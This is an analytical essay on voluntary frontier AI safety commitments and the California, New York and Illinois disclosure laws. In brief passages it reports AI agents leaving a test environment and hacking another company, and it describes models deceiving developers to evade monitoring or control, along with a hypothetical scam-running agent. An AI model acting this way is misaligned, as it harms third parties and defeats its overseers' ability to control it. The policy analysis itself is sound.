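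The Bletchley Declaration was an agreement between governments. Bengio and colleagues described it as singling out safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, and recognising wider concerns such as fairness and privacy. The summit led governments to commission the series of international assessments that Bengio chairs.

Four developers agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. The public learned this from journalists because the companies had no duty to report their own progress.

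The G7 group of large economies produced a parallel text in 2023, the Hiroshima code of conduct. It has 11 commitments covering data protection, risk management, technical standards and transparency reports. Wang and colleagues noted that companies did not sign up to it the way they had signed national commitments. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare than they were under the White House commitments, but the answers are self-reported.

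### The Seoul commitments, paragraph by paragraph

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit. They included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the main American developers. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

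AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. The opening repeats the eight White House promises almost item by item. The text adds a promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, and eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies would do.

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | What each company decides for itself |
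|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | When earlier assessment is appropriate, and which outside test results to consider |
| II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, including by securing unreleased weights | Which safeguards to use |
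| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it | Whether the safeguards have brought the risk back below the threshold |
| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all of the above | How much to invest |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | What is enough |
| VII | Publish how they are carrying out the other promises, and share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments | What is too sensitive to publish |
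| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all" | Whether outsiders take part |

The eight paragraphs refer to "severe risks" and "misuse" but do not mention any specific hazard, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company can therefore extend its framework to a new danger without anyone renegotiating the text, which is an advantage when nobody can predict what the next model will do, but it can also leave a danger out.

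This freedom matters most in Paragraph II. Companies should take "input" from governments on thresholds, explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable risk, but governments do not approve the thresholds. At the time, one of Google's thresholds was a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks. Another company could have set its threshold at attacks that only a state can manage today, and both would have complied. The only standard the text sets for the thresholds themselves is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them.

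A footnote lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of use "and/or other relevant risk factors". This is the closest the text comes to the language of the official risk assessments, but it does not mention conditions such as competitive pressure. Paragraph I can be read as a response to weak testing, and paragraph VII as a response to developers knowing more than governments, but both readings are inferences. The wording on early assessment is also loose enough that *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) is devoted to what companies should tell whom at that stage.

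Several people involved expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

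### Paris and New Delhi

Governments at Seoul wanted to go beyond thresholds that each company set for itself. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they aimed to develop proposals with companies and researchers for discussion before the French summit. The OECD surveyed experts on the subject and discussed the survey in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but the Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce a common set of thresholds. The leaders' statement from Paris was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. For frontier safety, Paris mattered mainly as the deadline for the frameworks companies had promised in Seoul.

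The emphasis had shifted further by February 2026, when India hosted the next summit. Bletchley's was called the AI Safety Summit, Paris's the AI Action Summit and India's the AI Impact Summit. In a foreword to the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion, openness and fair access to computing power and data. He also mentioned two ideas from Seoul, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments. But neither the Paris nor the Indian summit strengthened them, and further work on them passed to individual companies and legislatures.

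### How well companies kept the Seoul promises

Few companies were close to compliance when they signed. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a blog post from the time, used public information to check compliance with each paragraph of the commitments. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had set high-level thresholds and given some account of what they would do on reaching them, but found nothing comparable at the other signatories. The post was a quick, informal check that invited corrections, but one of its criticisms is easy to verify. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o and said that it had evaluated the model under its own safety framework and rated it medium risk or below. The company had not published the evaluations or the summary "scorecard" that the framework called for, so readers could not check the rating.

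Companies did better on their promise to publish a framework. In *Common Elements* (March 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked nine further company policies for the components it had found in earlier ones, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment.

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with frameworks in 2025, up from three at the time of the Seoul summit but fewer than the 16 original signatories. The shortfall depends partly on what counts as a framework, since METR mentioned "similar documents" from IBM and Samsung separately. The count also doesn't measure quality, so a company with a very high threshold and vague safeguards counts the same as a careful one.

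The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, tries to judge quality through a regular index. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

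The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, and several reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter AI safety. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases citing what competitors might do. This finding depends much less on judgement, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

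### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or pause development and deployment.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against theft by the most capable states, for instance, is now a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a "Risk Report" every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances,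 and a public list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for later models. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

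According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's explanation amounts to saying that unreliable testing and competitive pressure made its promise unworkable. Both are on the official lists of risk factors, though Anthropic did not cite those lists. Its explanation is a good argument for rules that bind every competitor at once, but a weaker one for disclosure rules in particular, because even if a law required all companies to publish their thresholds, they still could not tell when a model had crossed one.

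Critics saw the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, one person recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Critics also argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at will. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses and aimed at regulation.

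The old text gives each side some support. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The promise was therefore conditional, but the condition was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was firm. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably, because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

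It is also unclear whether Anthropic broke the commitments it made to governments at Seoul. The new policy is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, in which Anthropic committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But the Seoul text also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes the change and its reasons, which Anthropic did, so a signatory can follow the text's procedure and still withdraw the strongest promise in it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 2026.

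The dispute widened before Anthropic's stock market flotation. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, in which signatories including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained at length.

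Twelve days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed starting to train its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to this work. No specific incident prompted the delay. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, even when it is competing with other developers. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it, so outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether six weeks was enough.

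### What passed into law

The promise to publish a framework became a legal duty. Anthropic names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as rules that now require one, and Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three. SB 53 includes much of what the Seoul signatories agreed to put in their frameworks, such as thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. It also has provisions that the numbered Seoul paragraphs lack, including incident reports to the state and protection for whistleblowers. It omits the promises about labelling AI-generated content, researching societal risks and addressing global problems such as climate change.

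SB 53 also has no equivalent of the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stay too high, although the vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar ban. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides what happens when a model reaches them. California cannot enforce a promise to pause if the company removes it from its framework.

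## What California, New York and Illinois make developers publish

A year before he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much more ambitious bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, banned dangerous releases, and required developers to undergo audits and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. These details come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for a hearing that July.

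In his veto message, Newsom objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and was not based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he rejected the idea of waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

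SB 53 answers Newsom's complaint about evidence, since it is partly meant to produce some. It does little about his other two objections to SB 1047, because it still covers only the largest models and imposes the same duties whether people use a model to write poems or to run a power station. These limits are easier to defend in a disclosure law, because a duty to publish burdens developers less than a duty to build safeguards when it is applied to the wrong model. But anyone who found Newsom's objections convincing should have some of the same doubts about SB 53, which he signed.

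### How the bill changed between July and September 2025

In July, Wiener agreed to committee amendments that made SB 53 stricter and brought it closer to the working group's recommendations, though the bill was later weakened. The amendments would have required developers to publish the capability thresholds they used, tell the attorney general when a model first crossed certain ones, and disclose whether they could shut a model down. From 2030, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

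Amendments of 5 September removed or softened much of this. A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists the changes and attributes them to opponents' concerns. The committee's staff described the bill's approach as "light-touch" in July and "very light-touch" in September.

| Provision | Bill in July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Law as signed on 29 September 2025 |
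|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Content of the safety document | "Specific detail" on testing and safeguards, including how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
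| Report on a new model | Results of risk assessments, limits placed on outside testers and, if release would pose a catastrophic risk, the reasons for going ahead | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside involvement |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees whose job concerns the risk of critical safety incidents |
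| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| How the harm must arise | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

The September amendments also cut the maximum penalty, narrowed the list of reportable incidents and barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on the subject. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the bill's official summary, shows the phrase "specific detail" disappearing along with the reference to testing procedures. Losing that phrase matters because the law does not set the level of safety, so much of its value depends on how much developers have to explain.

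Some changes made the bill stricter for developers. Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition of catastrophic risk. The final text requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks as well as write, implement and publish them. It also places a short list of duties on developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July amendments would have left out.

The concessions did not immediately win over the main opponents. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted further amendments. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had appeared only days earlier.

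In his signing statement, which FPF's *California's SB 53* quotes, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. But ARI quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Both descriptions are reasonable, since a law can be a good model for other states because it is modest enough to pass.

### Who has to comply in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, so the law captures some of the gains that developers make after initial training. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it, the law applies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither stage exceeds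 the threshold by itself.

The law applies in full only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights. Only large developers face the civil penalty for breaking the disclosure rules.

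In July the Assembly committee justified adding the revenue test by citing the working group's view that training compute is an imperfect measure. But the working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small companies can build influential and risky models. The trade associations quoted this warning to the legislature in September, using the Chinese company DeepSeek as the example. The original figure of $100 million matched one that Anthropic had recently suggested in its proposal for a transparency law.

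As a result, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and be required to publish little more than a product description. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but changing them would require a new law.

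The trade associations also asked the legislature to specify that a developer's duties end when another company substantially modifies its frontier model. The final text includes no such rule, which leaves some doubt, particularly about open-weight models.

### The framework

A large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

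- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards in response to the results
- reviewing those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
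- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its own staff follow these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

None of these items sets a standard. The Assembly committee read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk, so a company could apparently meet the item on third parties by explaining that it uses none. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and co-authors listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still had to make.

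Unlike the Seoul commitments, the duty to comply makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published promises. But the developer can still change its framework without anyone's approval, even to drop a promise to pause. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The letter shows that the framework duty was meant to counter competitive pressure, one of the cross-cutting risk factors. The law stops large developers from gaining an advantage by publishing nothing, but they can still gain one by publishing a weaker framework than their rivals.

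### Reports on new models

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller developers, the report contains seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most companies would publish nearly all of this anyway to attract customers.

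Large developers have to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put these in a "system card" or "model card", the technical document that leading developers already tend to publish with a model. The Assembly committee observed that these cards vary widely in detail, which can make one model look safer than another just because its developer wrote less. SB 53 makes the headings uniform but lets each company choose its methods and the length, so readers will still struggle to compare results.

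The July bill would have required developers to disclose when outside testers got access and how much, whether they were independent, and whether the company restricted what they could say. These facts help a reader judge how much an outside test is worth. A tester with two days' access and a confidentiality agreement may report no problems for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Under the final law, however, a company may be able to meet the requirement by stating that a third party took part.

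Developers can also publish the report at the same time as they release the model, so outsiders get no time to object before release, although customers and researchers can use the report afterwards. The report does not have to describe the training data, but a separate California law already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about that data.

Developers may remove information from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies. SB 53 does not expressly grant that power, so a state official who doubts a redaction may first have to open an investigation.

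### Risks inside the company, and false statements

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Someone could steal it, or it could bypass the controls on the company's own network while helping with research. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

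The July bill would have made the assessments public. Now only officials with a specific need to know can read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The law's stated reason is that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold the details of a weakness but a poor one to withhold everything, since the law already lets companies redact sensitive passages from the documents they publish. The trade associations objected even to the confidential version, arguing that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state.

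Independent scientists cannot check the summaries, so oversight depends on whether the Office of Emergency Services has staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The September amendments added an exception to both rules for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception protects a company whose honest test result later proves wrong, which is sensible when testing is so unreliable, but it will also make some cases harder to win.

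The prohibition is less useful when a company's published documents are vague, because the attorney general then has little to compare with the company's conduct.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a published account is true. SB 53 protects those who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not those who report to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public as the result of a catastrophic risk.

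If an employee who qualifies for protection sues and shows that a report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. These rules cover risks from any foundation model, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from a model below the compute threshold.

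The main criticism is that few people qualify for protection. The July bill protected any employee, as well as outside firms that help to assess or manage catastrophic risk and those firms' staff. The final law covers only "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Assembly committee pointed out that removing contractors leaves outside testers and auditors with no protection under these provisions, though they are among the few outsiders who see a model before release. Bommasani and colleagues had raised the possibility of covering contractors.

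Other employees lose less protection than it first appears, because California's general whistleblower law still covers workers who report violations of state law. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its framework, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports such a breach can now rely on the general law. An engineer who reports that the company is following an inadequate framework has much less protection.

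The trade associations made the opposite criticism, arguing that existing law was sufficient, that one industry should not have its own rules, and that researchers can honestly disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. The last point has some merit, but the July version required only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk, and the final wording requires more.

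### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". A company has to set thresholds, apply safeguards and publish assessments only for risks that fall within it. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm itself must then meet three conditions:

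1. **Size.** It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.
2. **Single incident.** It arises from "a single incident involving a frontier model".
3. **Cause.** In that incident the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

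Serious injuries count the same as deaths toward the size condition, so a gas release that killed nobody but put 51 people in intensive care would meet it. Damage to intangible property also counts, but a fall in share value does not. A cyberattack that destroyed $200 million of data and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion would therefore not meet the condition.

The term "foreseeable" is hard to apply to AI because developers often fail to predict what a new model can do. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen rather than what the defendant actually foresaw, so a developer could not make a risk unforeseeable simply by refusing to test. But when the whole industry's tests are weak, even a reasonable developer may miss a danger.

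The law also excludes some risks, most importantly those from information that anyone could already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion reflects the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond existing sources. A model that corrects a novice's mistakes in the laboratory adds far more risk than one that repeats a textbook's description of anthrax.

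The condition about causes is met for weapons if the model helps a person, but for cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. Suppose a criminal uses a model at every step of an attack that shuts down a power grid, but personally chooses the targets and approves each move. Even if the damage exceeded $1 billion in one incident, the attack would probably not qualify because a human directed it. The July bill would have covered it, since its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The law's findings name AI-enabled hacking as a concern, but its definition leaves out attacks directed by a human, which may be the most familiar form.

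### General duties, particular hazards

This definition is in tension with the duties that depend on it, because the duties are general. Thresholds, outside assessment, security for model weights and internal governance can apply to any hazard, and they correspond fairly well to the cross-cutting risk factors. Outside assessment addresses unreliable testing, publication addresses the fact that developers know more than governments, and the item on standards addresses the lack of standards. This correspondence is an inference, because the law's findings refer to the working group's principles and to inconsistent reporting by developers but never mention risk factors.

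SB 53's definition, by contrast, lists particular hazards. A framework that covered weapons, unsupervised crime and loss of control would satisfy the law even if it left out sexual images of children, large-scale manipulation of voters or the failure of a model that many hospitals relied on. The Assembly committee's September analysis discusses several such harms at length, but the bill it analyzes does not cover them.

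Legislators had reason to name hazards, since a company needs to know what it must assess, and a duty to report on every possible harm could produce documents too long and vague to be useful. The committee also argued that each listed cause involves something that would have required expert knowledge before frontier models. That is convincing for nerve agents and sophisticated cyberattacks, but it hardly explains why assault and theft are included. The better explanation is that an AI system could now commit them without a human accomplice.

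The list of causes can also go out of date. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good defence of the general duties, but not of the list, which is as fixed as any prescriptive rule. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers three definitions of who and what the law regulates, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. Ziosi and co-authors have already urged California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, a development not on the list.

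### Harm that builds up over many small events

An invented example helps explain the single-incident condition. Suppose a developer releases an agent that turns out to run online scams without supervision, and over a year copies of it take $2,000 from each of 600,000 people. The total loss of $1.2 billion is above the threshold, and theft by false pretence is one of the listed causes. The remaining question is whether 600,000 thefts are a single incident.

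Under the July wording they would almost certainly have qualified, because the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law omits "scheme, or course of conduct" and does not define "incident". The state could argue that one faulty release is one incident, citing a clause that calls for a liberal reading of the law. The developer could answer that the legislature deliberately removed the broader wording. The developer seems to have the better argument, although no court had to decide the point in this example.

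A second hypothetical case falls more clearly outside SB 53. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to one death a week, the yearly total of 52 would exceed 50, but the deaths would occur separately, and bad advice is not a listed cause. The law would not require the developer to assess this risk, describe it in a framework or mention it in a transparency report.

Weak testing and rapid release to millions of users can lead to one huge disaster or to a large number of small harms, and the small harms require no major new capability. A law designed purely around cross-cutting risk factors would have little reason to treat the two outcomes differently. SB 53 does, so it is best understood as a law about catastrophes that uses general methods. The documents it requires may still reduce smaller harms indirectly, for example if a company improves its testing to meet its framework and catches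 other faults as well.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped the two with a Michigan bill as examples of a shift from liability towards transparency after the veto of SB 1047. All three would have made major developers publish "safety and security protocols", the name that SB 53 also used until September. Unlike SB 53, the New York bill would also have prohibited the release of some dangerous models, a substantive duty of the kind Newsom had vetoed.

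It is less clear what the bill contained on audits and whistleblowers. In July the California Assembly committee called independent audits arguably the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53. In its September comparison, the committee no longer mentioned audits but still said that RAISE protected contractors as well as employees. Both analyses link to a version of the bill labelled "A", which may not be the text that passed.

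Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026, before any of the act's duties had taken effect, removed the ban on releases, sharply reduced the maximum penalties, and made the act much more like SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes a definition of catastrophic risk with the same thresholds, three groups of causes and single-incident condition as SB 53's. The year of small thefts would therefore be just as doubtful a case in New York.

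The publication duties also follow California's pattern. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports. Companies that already comply in California may have little new to write.

New York's main addition is a supervisor, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027. They must also file a disclosure statement and pay fees. California has no such register, so each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and outsiders may notice a mistake only when a company doesn't publish an expected document. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's act does not name any companies, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register.

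A specialised office with its own income could eventually do some of the checking that SB 53 largely does not provide for. But New York's office appointed its first full-time employee only in September 2026, less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

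Legislators in California and New York both considered stronger measures before settling on disclosure. California dropped its planned audits, and New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases. Reasoning from risk factors therefore does not fully explain why they chose disclosure. Political resistance to stronger duties was at least as important in California, where the committee said the September changes were a response to opposition.

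### Illinois and the three laws compared

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, also requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites the act, SB 53, RAISE and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on such frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

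Anyone in New York or Illinois can read a framework that a company posts online for California, so a second or third state's publication law matters mainly if it requires different content, gives another authority the power to enforce it, or stays in force after the first is repealed. New York's register and Illinois's yearly audits are therefore more significant than the duties that the three states share.

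| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a covered model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue of a large frontier developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Published framework from large developers | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
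| Publication by smaller frontier developers | Basic transparency report with each new model | Transparency reports | Most of the law's duties do not apply to them |
| Information filed with the state, apart from incident reports | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Registration and a disclosure statement | Disclosures from January 2027 |

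## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and they define the term narrowly and in the same words. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents left a test environment and hacked another company, and California took the view that the event fell below the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53.

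### What an incident report is for

An incident report can warn people who are still in danger, help researchers and other developers learn how AI systems fail, or help the state hold a company to account. The best design for a reporting rule depends on which of these aims it is meant to serve.

A report meant as a warning has to be fast, even if the facts are incomplete, and has to reach somebody who can act, such as the police or the owner of a network under attack. It is most useful before anyone suffers harm. Reports meant for learning can wait a few weeks until the developer understands the cause, but learning depends on having many reports, including reports of events that harmed nobody, and on engineers who write frankly because they do not expect punishment. Reports used to hold a company accountable have to name it and provide evidence that a court will accept. Accountability also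 requires a clear definition of what must be reported, since it would be unfair to fine a company for missing a duty it could not have recognised.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that developers send safety-critical information to governments and to one another, and that independent experts in universities and civil society also receive the key points. Under the state laws, reports go only to government. That is enough for accountability, but other developers must wait for officials to pass on a warning.

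Legislators mostly defended the reporting duty as a warning system. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". In California, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected reporting to help people find and reduce potential harms before they grew into catastrophes. The definition of a reportable incident that both states adopted fits this aim poorly, because most of it applies only after the harm has happened.

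### The four parts of the definition

A critical safety incident is any one of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

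Under the part on weights, a theft must be reported only if it leads to an injury. One minor injury is enough, so the threshold is far lower than the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. That connection can be hard to prove. A thief might use the weights months later in another country, and the developer would have to hear of the injury and trace it to the theft before it had anything to report.

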